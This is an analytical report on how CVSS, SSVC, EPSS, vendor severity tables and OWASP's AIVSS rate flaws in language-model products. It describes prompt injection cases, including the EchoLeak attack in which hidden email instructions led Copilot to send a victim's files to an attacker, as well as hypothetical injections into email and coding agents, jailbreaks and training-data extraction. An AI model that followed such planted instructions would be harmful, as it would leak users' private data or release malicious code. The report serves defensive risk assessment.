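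The 75.1% shows that a diligent investigator who starts from a general grade will usually find a local reason to change it, but it is not an error rate for the vendors' grades. Studies of software libraries, which Goldberg and Engelberg summarise, support this. One manual study of 60 projects found that as many as 73.3% of those with outdated libraries were not exposed to the flaws in them. Another found that fewer than 1% of the packages in Maven, a large collection of Java software, could call a vulnerable function in a library they depended on.

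For anyone who fills in environmental metrics, the location of the evidence may matter more than the headline figure. An analyst who examined only the flagged resource would have lacked the deciding fact in 49.0% of the verdicts that the researchers could trace. That fact was in a connected resource in 29.8% of the traced verdicts and in another security product's data in 19.2%. Language models labelled where each deciding fact was by reading the agent's records, and they counted ambiguous cases as facts about the flagged resource itself.

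### Whether people can supply the context

People don't often adjust vulnerability ratings for context. Eitel (2020), in *Environmental Aware Vulnerability Scoring*, observed that engineers tend to ignore environmental metrics because vulnerability databases and most tools' results leave them out. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. They found that 55% used at least one of the two optional scores in version 3.1, which adjust for time and environment, and 70% wanted to. Employers mostly decided whether respondents used these scores.

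Some evidence suggests that people find the adjustments hard. In *Estimating the Assessment Difficulty of CVSS Environmental Metrics*, Allodi, Biagioni and colleagues (2017) gave 29 master's students two case studies of companies that handle card payments. The students set the security requirements for several flaws, then set them again after each company had reorganised its network to meet the payment industry's security standard. One company had a flat network, where all machines could reach one another, and the other had a segmented network, which kept the machines handling card data apart from the rest.

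An expert who helped write CVSS supplied the reference answers. The researchers counted a student's answer as correct if the score moved in the same direction as the expert's, or stayed the same when the expert's did. By this lenient standard, students were right 83% of the time on the flat network and 59% of the time on the segmented one. They had more trouble with flaws in operating systems and network equipment than with flaws in applications.

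The students always did the flat network first, and the segmented one had eight flaws instead of four, so tiredness may explain some of the drop. Experienced staff who know their own network might do much better. But the students had the easier part of the job, because they set only the security requirements and didn't have to work out whether a firewall changed the attack vector. The difficulty caused by segmentation is awkward because companies segment their networks for protection, and environmental scoring is supposed to give them credit for it.

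People also disagree about the base values that an operator leaves unchanged. Wunder and colleagues asked each of their 196 participants to score four flaws from a set of eight. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% chose the official attack vector, Network, and 30% chose Local. For a flaw in the document reader Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose the official answer, Local, and 40% chose Network. If a flaw gives an attacker full control of a machine once the victim opens a file, choosing Network instead of Local raises its version 3.1 score from 7.8 to 8.8.

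Participants disagreed most about the scope metric, splitting roughly 60 to 40 on each of the five flaws where the researchers examined it. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". Version 4.0 has no scope metric, which may make ratings more consistent.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people gave the official answers. Consulting the documentation while scoring helped, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

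The researchers chose flaws and metrics that experts argue about, so everyday disagreement is probably lower. But they also avoided the metrics that depend most on context, because testing those fairly would have required much longer descriptions. Even for the metrics the study focused on, participants complained of missing context 8 times about the attack vector and 67 times about the three impact metrics. An assessment typically took five minutes, which is hardly long enough to trace a security group to its load balancers and check whether they face the internet.

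### What language models do with a description alone

Software could do some of this work, but it would need the same facts. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, gave six language models the written descriptions of more than 31,000 CVE records and asked for the eight base metrics of version 3.1. They withheld the CVE identifiers so that the models couldn't recall the published scores. As a baseline, they calculated how often always choosing the most common value would be right. These are the results for six of the metrics.

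| Metric | Always choosing the commonest value | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | 84% | 85% |
| Attack vector | 73% | 89% |
| User interaction | 63% | 89% |
| Privileges required | 50% | 72% |
| Scope | 68% | 77% |
| Confidentiality impact | 45% | 76% |

The models were useful on most metrics but almost useless on attack complexity, where answering "Low" every time would have done nearly as well. They also tended to make mistakes on the same records, and combining their answers barely improved the results. Jafarikhah and colleagues concluded that many descriptions are ambiguous or leave out facts that the score depends on. The best models in the test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025. Newer models no doubt read more carefully, but they can't recover facts missing from a description, such as whether an attacker needs an account. Even a perfect reader wouldn't match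 all the published scores used as correct answers, because people assigned those scores with the inconsistencies that Wunder and colleagues measured.

A system that starts with local information can do much better. Goldberg and Engelberg describe CVE-LLM, a language model system that reads a manufacturer's descriptions of its own equipment along with notices from suppliers. In production, it scored 0.98 out of 1 on the environmental metrics, using a measure that counts both wrong and missed answers. Experts were checking its output, which may have made agreement more likely, and a manufacturer with good records is an easier case than most. Even so, much of the difference probably comes from the information the model was given.

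### Decisions in place of scores

SSVC, the decision-tree alternative to CVSS, also requires local facts. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes separate trees for suppliers, who write fixes; deployers, who install them; and coordinators, who handle reports of flaws. A deployer answers four questions.

| Question | Answers, least urgent first |
|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | No evidence, public attack method, active attacks |
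| How exposed is the system? | Small, Controlled, Open |
| Can an attacker automate the whole attack? | No, Yes |
| How badly could people or the organisation suffer? | Low, Medium, High, Very high |

Each of the 72 possible combinations leads to one of four outcomes. Defer means doing nothing for now, and Scheduled means making the repair during routine maintenance. Out-of-cycle means acting sooner than usual, and Immediate means using every available resource and stopping normal operations if necessary.

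For the bug in the picture library, the museum would rate exposure as Small, because its screen has no network connection, and would presumably rate harm as Low. The hospital would rate its website's exposure as Open, and would rate harm as Very high if losing the server would stop several of the hospital's essential functions.

SSVC improves on an environmental score by ending with an action and a degree of urgency. A manager can read the four answers and dispute any of them. The question about harm also covers injury, environmental damage, financial loss and psychological harm, whereas CVSS mostly describes effects on data and services. Exposure and potential harm depend largely on the system, so an organisation can reuse much of its answers to those questions for the next flaw.

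Unlike CVSS, the suppliers' tree accounts for attacks that work only some of the time. The attacker's level of control is rated Partial if the attack offers only "an importantly low stochastic opportunity for total control". The definition doesn't give a figure for how low that is.

SSVC still requires knowledge of the network. Someone who can't tell whether a system is reachable can't answer the exposure question, and a wrong answer may change the outcome. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) applied CISA's version of the tree to 600 flaws in Microsoft products. They didn't know how much any particular organisation depended on those products, so they ran the tree with each possible level of dependence. More than half of the flaws landed in the top three priority categories when dependence was set to high, but only a few dozen did when it was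 set to medium. A published SSVC result that assumes one level of dependence is therefore no better than a base score for an organisation with a different level.

### Predicting exploitation

FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model calculates this probability each day from data such as the product's vendor, the flaw's age, online mentions and published attack code. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization (2023)* describes training the third version on 6.4 million observed exploitation attempts. Its developers found that an organisation using this version to choose repairs would fix more of the flaws that attackers exploited, with less wasted work, than one using CVSS. A fourth version followed in 2025.

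An environmental score includes little about the likelihood of exploitation, apart from the exploit maturity metric if the operator adds it. EPSS provides a free estimate of that likelihood, which changes when attackers' behaviour changes. People can also test the estimate by checking whether attackers exploit about one in ten of the flaws that score 10%, whereas there is no comparable test for a severity of 7.5.

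EPSS leaves out local context by design. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that EPSS doesn't account for the environment, any safeguards in it or the harm an attack would do. EPSS estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited somewhere in the world, so a vulnerable package gets the same score in a service with no running copies as in a busy one. FIRST also tells users to ignore the estimate when they have evidence that attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

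Koscinski and colleagues found EPSS's predictions weak. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that CISA listed as exploited had ever scored above 50% before the listing. This is a severe test, though. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, notes in its EPSS guidance that the vast majority of CVEs have less than a 1% chance of exploitation, so a score of 10% is already a strong warning. Some flaws also become public only because attackers are already using them, which leaves no time for a forecast.

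EPSS's need for a CVE identifier is a more serious limit. CERT/CC notes that EPSS can't help with flaws that a supplier hasn't yet published, or with misconfigurations, which never receive identifiers. It would not have scored the security group that accepted traffic from anywhere, and it would not score a prompt injection weakness without a CVE record.

### When the systems disagree

Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, SSVC, EPSS and a fourth system that estimates exploitability from written descriptions. Only five of the 600 Microsoft flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. When the researchers sorted the scores into bands, the systems agreed about as often as they would have by chance. The bands exaggerate the conflict somewhat, because nearly all EPSS scores fall in the lowest one. When flaws were compared by rank instead, CVSS and EPSS had a weak to moderate correlation. Some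 disagreement is also expected between a measure of harm and a measure of likelihood.

A power company shows why the difference matters. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, scored the flaws in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network that attackers struck in 2015. EPSS scores for equipment in substations were very low, which the researchers put down to criminals having little way to make money from it. They extended the forecast to a year by assuming that the monthly probability p stays constant:

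Probability over a year = 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30)

A 1% monthly chance of exploitation becomes 11.5% over a year. But this is still the chance of exploitation anywhere, and the formula doesn't account for a grid operator in a country at war, which has reason to expect attackers who aren't motivated by money.

Hellsten and colleagues found strong disagreement among CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a private system at Lockheed Martin, where several of them work, and they suggested combining scores into one. A combined score would give a security team a single list to work through, but it would hide why each flaw ranks where it does, and the remedy depends on the reason. A team can often deal with a severe flaw on an exposed machine by closing off access. If attackers have started using a flaw on a machine that has to stay open, the team has to fix the flaw itself.

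## Whether an AI flaw has a severity apart from the product

Goldberg and Engelberg's agent started from a vendor's grade, and an operator who fills in environmental metrics starts from a supplier's base score. Both then adjust the rating for local facts. It isn't obvious that a flaw in a language model has a general rating to adjust.

The argument that there isn't one has two premises:

1. A base score describes a fixed vulnerable system that has a worst case of its own.
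2. A model's susceptibility to prompt injection does harm only through what a product lets the model do.

If both are true, the flaw has no impact value until somebody names a product. CVSS gives any flaw without impact a score of 0, so an analyst who scores the model by itself must either publish a 0, which would mislead everyone who builds on the model, or imagine a product and score that.

For example, an analyst rating the hypothetical model that obeys hidden instructions in 20% of attempts can't determine from the model alone whether to record the impact as a distorted summary or as harmful code released to customers. NVIDIA makes much the same point when it says that vulnerabilities nearly always belong to applications.

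### Software libraries raise the same problem

The first premise is too strong. FIRST says the base score "assumes the reasonable worst-case impact across different deployed environments", so the worst case depends partly on where people install the software. Under FIRST's guidance, analysts score the picture library by assuming the network access and privileges of a hypothetical program that uses it, and nobody concludes from this that bugs in libraries have no severity.

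An analyst could treat the hypothetical model in the same way. Many products feed a model emails and web pages, so the analyst would assume that strangers can reach it over a network. Some products give the model powerful credentials and let it work through a queue unattended, so the analyst would also assume that the model has high privileges, that an attack needs no help from a user, and that the damage would spread to other systems. The CVSS 3.1 vector is then AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H, which scores 10.0.

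However, almost any other language model would also score 10.0. Because CVSS doesn't account for success rates, even a model that follows hidden instructions in only 1% of attempts would have the same vector. The score is defensible as a worst case, but it can't help a company choose between models or decide which flaw to deal with first.

Severity scores are more informative for library bugs than for prompt injection because a library bug usually limits what the attacker can do. Some bugs let an attacker run code and others only crash the program, and an analyst can often tell which from the faulty lines. An attacker who injects instructions can ask for anything, so what the attack can do is limited only by what the most powerful product using the model allows.

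Product makers can also avoid a library's flaw by never calling the faulty function. A language model has no separate faulty function, because it handles a stranger's text the same way as its owner's. The product maker would have to keep strangers' text out of the model's input altogether, which would make an email assistant useless.

People use the same model for trivia and for running servers, so if an analyst tried to avoid the uniform 10.0 by assuming a more typical product, the score would mostly reflect which product the analyst chose. A supplier would help its customers more by publishing the attack success rate on a stated set of attacks and letting whoever builds the product assess the impact.

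### Flaws that do harm without tools

The second premise holds up well for prompt injection. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explains that severity depends on how a product uses the manipulated response. If only the attacker sees the response, Microsoft doesn't count the flaw as a vulnerability within scope. Severity rises if the product shows the response to other people or uses it to make decisions about them. Even the chatbot without tools fits this pattern, because the harm comes from the product showing a doctored summary to a reader who trusts it.

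The possible harm from a jailbreak, by contrast, depends mainly on the information the model can provide, which is largely settled once its developer has finished training it. If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the attacker has what he wants as soon as he reads the answer. The model doesn't need access to a mailbox or credentials, so almost any product that passes on its text will do. A product can still add a filter or restrict who may use it.

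CVSS would have trouble with this harm even if the product were known, because no secret has leaked and the service is still running. An analyst could call the broken refusal a loss of integrity, since somebody has changed the model's behaviour without permission. But that loss would look the same whether the model produced instructions for a nerve agent or a rude poem. The Safety value in version 4.0 doesn't solve the problem, because suppliers can't use it in a base score and it covers injuries caused by disrupting a system.

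In training-data extraction, an attacker questions a model until it repeats text that it memorised during training. If that text includes private medical notes, the notes are stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), so every copy of the model contains them. The model is the vulnerable system, and the loss of confidentiality depends on what the developer trained it on. If any stranger could extract a large number of confidential records, the flaw could have the same vector as the worked example, which scores 7.5. A company that lets only its own staff query the model could lower the score, but that is an ordinary environmental adjustment.

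Model theft also has its own worst case, in which an attacker copies the weights or queries the model often enough to train a working imitation. The loss falls on the developer, and its size depends on whether the weights were secret. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in an early Microsoft guide to flaws in machine learning, noted that someone with a copy can also develop attacks on the original offline, where its owner can't see the attempts.

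The weaker argument against base scores, that a score for the model alone tells people very little, therefore holds for prompt injection. It doesn't apply to training-data extraction or model theft, which CVSS can describe reasonably well without a product. Jailbreaks need a different measure of harm whether or not anyone names a product.

### Fifty-six attacks scored without a product

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) asked whether existing rating systems can tell attacks on language models apart. They collected 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types. Two were jailbreaks, one for attackers who can see inside the model and one for those who can't. The others were prompt injection, evasion (small changes to an input that make a model misjudge it), extraction, inference about whether a record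 was in the training data, and poisoning of the model or its data. Most of the extraction attacks recovered training data rather than copying the model.

They rated every attack with four systems: CVSS version 3.1 (base metrics only), the suppliers' tree from SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. DREAD, an older method from Microsoft, averages scores out of ten for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating, from a non-profit that works on web security, combines fifteen scores into a likelihood and an impact, then multiplies the two.

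Rating 56 attacks this way by hand would have taken experts a long time, so the researchers had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity each give a value for every factor, then averaged the values after checking the models' reasoning. To test the method, they had the models score nine older CVE records. The models' CVSS vectors matched the published ones in seven cases, but their SSVC ratings matched in full only once. The researchers attributed the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments. The CVSS matches are weak evidence because the published scores were years old and the models may have reproduced them from training data. Jafarikhah and colleagues withheld CVE identifiers to guard against this.

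The researchers' checks also affected the scores. When GPT-4o rated one type of jailbreak as harming only confidentiality, they asked whether it also harmed integrity, given how it manipulated the model's internals, and GPT-4o changed its answer. When it gave two attacks identical OWASP marks, they asked for distinct evaluations, and it moved several marks by a point. These requests caused some of the variation in scores, which is a problem because the study was measuring that variation.

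The researchers measured how much each factor varied within each type of attack. For numerical ratings they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For categories they used entropy, which is zero when every attack gets the same value and rises as the values spread out. Most factors varied little. The CVSS attack vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and 53 were rated under SSVC as having a published proof of concept. Attack complexity varied the most of the CVSS metrics. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the existing systems are inadequate for attacks on language models.

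The final ratings give a more mixed picture.

| System | Ratings of the 56 attacks |
|---|---|
| CVSS | 22 Medium, 32 High, 2 Critical |
| SSVC | 1 Defer, 8 Scheduled, 47 Immediate |

The SSVC results are nearly useless for setting priorities, since 47 attacks share the highest urgency. The CVSS scores vary more, from 5.9 to 9.3 for prompt injection alone, but a few are wrong. For example, two jailbreaks with identical vectors have scores of 7.5 and 7.1, although the formula gives 7.5 for both.

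Low variation in scores doesn't show that a rating system is bad. Eight ways of slipping an instruction into the same model might do equal harm, and a good system should then score them equally. The researchers had no independent measure of harm to compare the scores with, so they couldn't show that the systems missed real differences.

They also named no product. The scorers had to guess what each attack would reach, and they chose Network nearly every time because people usually use language models online. Mansour Bahar and Wazan list the absence of "target-specific context" among the reasons for their result. The study therefore fits the view that the product supplies most of the information about severity, but doesn't test that view. A direct test would score one attack in several products and measure how much the scores differed. Nagaraja and Bahsi have since replied to the study in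 work on attack graphs.

Among other changes, Mansour Bahar and Wazan recommend that future systems take attack success rates into account. They note that a jailbreak that often fails may still succeed over many attempts. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) allows anyone to add a new group of metrics to the standard ones if they leave the existing definitions and formulas unchanged. AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents, is one attempt to build on CVSS.

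### Microsoft's severity tables

Microsoft built Copilot, its AI assistant, so it can rate a reported flaw without having to imagine the product around it. Its security staff rate such reports Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. They use Microsoft's published tables as guidelines and also consider how easy each flaw is to exploit.

The tables rate prompt injection by its outcome and have no row for a model that is merely easy to inject. Prompt injection is Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything (a zero-click attack). If the user has to click on something, the rating drops to Important.

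For attacks that draw information out of a model, the rating depends on how sensitive the information is.

| Attack | Confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Working out a missing detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Reconstructing a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
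| Extracting another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
| Stealing the model's design or weights | Critical | Important | Low |

These ratings apply only if the attacker can be confident or accurate enough, since a guess that someone's record was in the training data reveals little. Except for the row on other users' inputs, the ratings depend on facts about the model and its training, which Microsoft can know before it builds a product. This matches the distinction between prompt injection and attacks that do harm without tools.

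The tables also reflect the priorities of a company that owns valuable models. Stealing a confidential model is Critical, while reconstructing confidential records about other people is only Important. A patient whose notes were in the training data might well reverse those ratings.

When Microsoft first announced these categories, it listed extraction of the system prompt as a type of vulnerability, but its current tables exclude it. That seems reasonable if developers keep passwords and other secrets out of the system prompt, as they should.

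Microsoft doesn't give harmful content a severity rating. It decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, based on factors such as how detailed the response was and whether the information was already available. Content about chemical or biological weapons counts only if it includes information that the public can't readily find, which is a sensible condition. Abusive language and help with weapons are both on the list of concerns, but the published scheme has no way to record that help with weapons is far worse.

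Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, suggests that each customer should define its own severity levels for harmful content. She writes for Intigriti, which runs bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. She would keep CVSS for cases such as a customer-service chatbot that reveals someone else's order. But she argues that the rating for hateful language should depend on where it appears, because it would do a company much more damage in the marketing for a children's book than on an internal page.

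This works for damage to a company's reputation, which the company is well placed to judge. It works less well for weapons instructions, where the people at risk aren't the company's customers. Intigriti is also paid to design such tables, so it has a commercial reason to find CVSS insufficient.

### Bug bounties at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has one bounty for security vulnerabilities and another for problems that may not qualify as vulnerabilities. Its *Safety Bug Bounty* covers attacks in which text from a third party "is able to reliably hijack a victim's agent", for example to steal data. Like Microsoft's tables, this rule concerns what happens to a victim in a working product. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* adds that other harmful actions by an agent can qualify if the harm is plausible and material.

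OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of the programme, although it sometimes runs private bounties for them. According to SecurityWeek, the company may consider flaws that lead directly to user harm if there is a specific way to fix them. That condition probably explains some of the reluctance about jailbreaks, because a developer can patch a faulty permission check, but blocking one jailbreak often leaves many similar ones working.

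OpenAI's rules also set a minimum success rate, which CVSS lacks. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The hypothetical model's 20% flaw would not qualify, even in the coding agent with access to live systems. This threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it would be a poor measure of severity, because an attacker who sends four emails, each with an independent 20% chance of working, has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

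Google sorts its products into tiers, and its AI bounty pays different amounts for the same type of attack with the same outcome, depending on the product's tier. SecurityWeek reports that the bounty pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for a similar attack in a standard one. These rewards aren't severity ratings, since they also reflect which reports Google most wants to receive.

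### EchoLeak

In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a record of an injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a worker's emails and documents. The flaw is better known as EchoLeak. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) describes how it worked. An attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later retrieved that email as background for an answer, the model followed the instructions and sent private information to the attacker, without the victim having to click on anything. This information could include chat histories, Teams conversations and files stored in OneDrive or SharePoint.

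This is Critical by Microsoft's own tables, and Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of 9.3. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5, or High. Both vectors, listed in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), record that anyone could attack over a network without special access or a victim's help, and that the loss of confidentiality was High. They differ on two metrics. Microsoft recorded a changed scope and a Low integrity impact, while NVD recorded an unchanged scope and no integrity impact. NVD's vector is identical to the one in the worked example.

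The version 3.1 formula shows how much each disagreement matters.

| Scope | Integrity impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 (NVD) |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 |
| Changed | None | 8.6 |
| Changed | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Neither organisation gave a reason in the record. NVD does explain some of its other disagreements. For example, in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2025), an analyst changed one flaw's attack complexity to Low after finding no race condition and no secret the attacker needed. For EchoLeak, the most likely explanations come from FIRST's guidance and the wording of the record.

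According to FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1, an attack on a website's database doesn't usually count as a change of scope, because the website and the database share credentials. Copilot reads documents with the user's own permissions, so an analyst could likewise treat Copilot and the documents as a single domain. But OneDrive and Teams are separate services from Copilot, so an analyst could just as reasonably decide that the scope had changed. Wunder and colleagues' participants also disagreed more about scope than about any other metric.

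Microsoft may have counted the attacker's control over what Copilot wrote as an integrity impact. The record's one-sentence description mentions only information disclosure, so someone scoring from it alone would probably choose None for integrity.

The disagreement had little practical effect because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers had no update to install. For software that customers run themselves, a 1.8-point difference could determine whether they install a fix that night or at the end of the month.

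The record lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product and doesn't mention the model inside it. Both organisations could assign a High confidentiality impact because they knew what Copilot could read. A score for the model alone would lack that information. Naming the product made it possible to score the flaw, but scorers could still disagree about where the product ended.

Injection flaws in a single product can differ widely in severity. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53774* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives a score of 6.5 to a flaw that disclosed information through Copilot's business chat. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59286* (2025) gives 9.3 to another disclosure flaw found in the same product two months later. INCIBE classes both as command injection, so a single severity score for "injection in Copilot" would have been far too high or too low for at least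 one of them.

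## Scoring one AI flaw in three products

In the hypothetical chatbot, email assistant and coding agent, the model obeys hidden instructions in 20% of attempts. Each maker knows as much about its own product as Microsoft knew about Copilot, so each can work out an environmental score for this shared flaw.

### Three environmental scores

Suppose the model's supplier has published the worst-case version 3.1 vector, which assumes powerful credentials and has a base score of 10.0. Each product maker keeps the values that fit and overrides the rest. All three keep Network as the attack vector, since an outsider can get text to the model over the internet. They keep Low for attack complexity and None for privileges, and leave the security requirements at the default. The other five base metrics depend on the product.

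(a) The chatbot's user has to paste in the doctored article, so user interaction is Required. The attack distorts a summary, which is a Low loss of integrity. It doesn't reveal confidential data, interrupt the service or affect any other system.

(b) The email assistant reads the newsletter during ordinary use. Its owner has to ask for a summary, but Microsoft and NVD both recorded no user interaction for EchoLeak in a very similar situation, so the maker does too. The attacker can ask for anything in the mailbox, so the loss of confidentiality is High. He can also send mail in the owner's name but can't alter existing messages, so the maker sets integrity to Low. The scope is Changed because the mailbox belongs to a separate service.

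(c) A developer assigns bug reports to the coding agent, so user interaction is Required. The supplier's other values fit because harmful code in a live service can steal, alter or destroy almost anything the service handles.

| | Chatbot | Email assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interaction | Required | None | Required |
| Scope | Unchanged | Changed | Changed |
| Confidentiality impact | None | High | High |
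| Integrity impact | Low | Low | High |
| Availability impact | None | None | High |
| Supplier's values overridden | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Exploitability | 2.835 | 3.887 | 2.835 |
| Impact | 1.412 | 4.715 | 6.128 |
| Environmental score | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.7 |

The changed scope brings in the 1.08 multiplier for the email assistant and the coding agent. (The base equation, which differs slightly, gives the coding agent 9.6.)

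The flaw is Medium in the chatbot and Critical in the other two products, and nearly all of the difference comes from what each product lets the model do. CVSS therefore accounts quite well for the main way context affects the severity of prompt injection, if someone who knows the product fills in the metrics.

The supplier contributed very little, because the only values all three makers kept were a Network attack vector, Low attack complexity and no required privileges, which would fit almost any language model that reads strangers' text. If the supplier had published the chatbot's vector instead, with its score of 4.3, the email assistant's maker would have had to override three values and the coding agent's maker four to reach the same scores.

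Some of the makers' choices are debatable. If the email assistant's maker counted the request for a summary as user interaction, the score would fall from 9.3 to 8.2. If the assistant could email an accountant with instructions to pay a bill, the maker might set integrity to High, which would raise the score to the cap of 10.0, above the coding agent's.

That would be an odd result, since one attack exposes a single mailbox and the other puts harmful code into software used by all of a company's customers. Even with the original values, the two are only 0.4 points apart. FIRST says version 3.1 leaves out factors such as the number of customers, the money lost and threats to life, and tells organisations to consider them separately. The security requirements help a little, since a hobbyist running the same coding agent on a toy project could set all three to Low, which would reduce the score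 from 9.7 to 8.0.

### What the three scores leave out

The 20% success rate fits neither value of attack complexity. In version 3.1, complexity is Low if the attacker "can expect repeatable success". It is High if he can't succeed at will and must put measurable effort into preparing or carrying out the attack. An attacker who emails the assistant can't count on any one message working, but sending another takes almost no effort.

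| Attack complexity | Chatbot | Email assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| High | 3.1 | 7.5 | 8.4 |

Choosing High would move the email assistant and the coding agent from Critical to High severity. But neither value would distinguish this model from one that obeys 1% of the time. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends ten newsletters has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once against this model and about 10% against the other.

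The success rate can also change without anyone touching the product, because a model's supplier may replace the model every few months. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a composite risk score for AI systems, cites earlier work on how vulnerabilities in AI platforms tend to change as the systems drift. FIRST describes base metrics as constant over time, which is reasonable for faulty code that stays the same until someone repairs it. If a model update raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, none of the three scores would change.

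Human oversight has little effect on a CVSS score. Suppose the company with the coding agent requires an engineer to approve every release. The User Interaction metric has only two values in version 3.1, and the maker has already set it to Required because a developer assigns the bug reports, so adding a second person doesn't change it. The company could argue that the review makes the attack complex or limits its impact, but FIRST gives no rule for either.

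Memory has a similar problem. If the email assistant can store notes, the attacker might instruct it to remember to forward every bank statement from now on. Deleting the newsletter would no longer end the attack, but the score stays at 9.3 because the confidentiality impact was already High.

Base scores capture harm from content least well. As with jailbreaks, an analyst can record only a loss of integrity. If the chatbot's altered summary gave the wrong dose of a medicine, the analyst could raise that loss from Low to High, which would make the score 6.5. But the analyst would have to know what people use the chatbot for, and people ask a general-purpose chatbot about both medicines and football results.

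### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP, the web security non-profit that developed the OWASP Risk Rating, also created the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) in an attempt to add some of these missing properties to CVSS. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that the system was a draft and that version 1.0 was due in 2026. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). In mid-2026, the security vendor Spektion still described 0.8 as the current version, and no later one appears to have followed.

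OWASP's premise is that an agent's abilities amplify ordinary flaws. Its example is a SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. OWASP considers the flaw dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the results to a competitor.

An analyst measures this amplification by scoring the agent on ten factors. Each factor gets 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is fully present and 0.5 for anything in between, such as memory that lasts only one session.

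| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful, such as control of cloud servers |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain-language prompts directly drive actions |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Acts on a wide range of signals from them |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary widely and safeguards are weak |
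| Opacity | Complete, traceable logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Can take on other roles or accounts |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works within a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

The analyst adds up the ten scores and puts the total into this formula:

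AIVSS = (Base + (10 − Base) × Factor sum ÷ 10 × Threat) × Mitigation

The expression 10 − Base is the gap between the flaw's base score and the top of the scale. The factors determine how much of that gap is added to the score, and OWASP calls the increase the uplift. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working attack and 0.5 if nobody has reported one. The default is 0.97. OWASP argues that an attacker needs little time to turn a published prompt injection into a real attack, because the injection is often just a paragraph of ordinary language. The mitigation multiplier is 1 if safeguards are absent or weak, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong and tested.

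Two of OWASP's examples have a factor sum of 6.5. In one, a programming mistake leaves gaps in the logs of several agents, so nobody can reconstruct an incident. In the other, a government's hackers contribute malicious code to an open-source library, and the code takes over any machine where an agent loads it. Both examples use the default threat and mitigation values.

| Step | Missing logs | Malicious library |
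|---|---|---|
| Base score | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| Room left below 10 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Uplift (room × 0.65 × 0.97) | 2.963 | 0.441 |
| AIVSS score | 8.3 | 9.7 |

Before the adjustment, these flaws were 4.0 points and two severity bands apart. Afterwards, they are about 1.5 points and one band apart, although they had the same factor sum.

### What the formula does to a ranking

The effect is easier to see if the factor sum divided by ten, times the threat multiplier, is written as k. The formula then becomes:

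AIVSS = (Base × (1 − k) + 10 × k) × Mitigation

When two flaws have the same k and the same mitigation, the formula moves both scores towards 10 and shrinks the gap between them, but it can't reverse their order. In the two examples k is 0.6305, so the gap shrinks to 37% of its original size. If every factor is at its maximum and attackers are using the flaws, k reaches 1 and every flaw in the agent scores 10 before mitigation.

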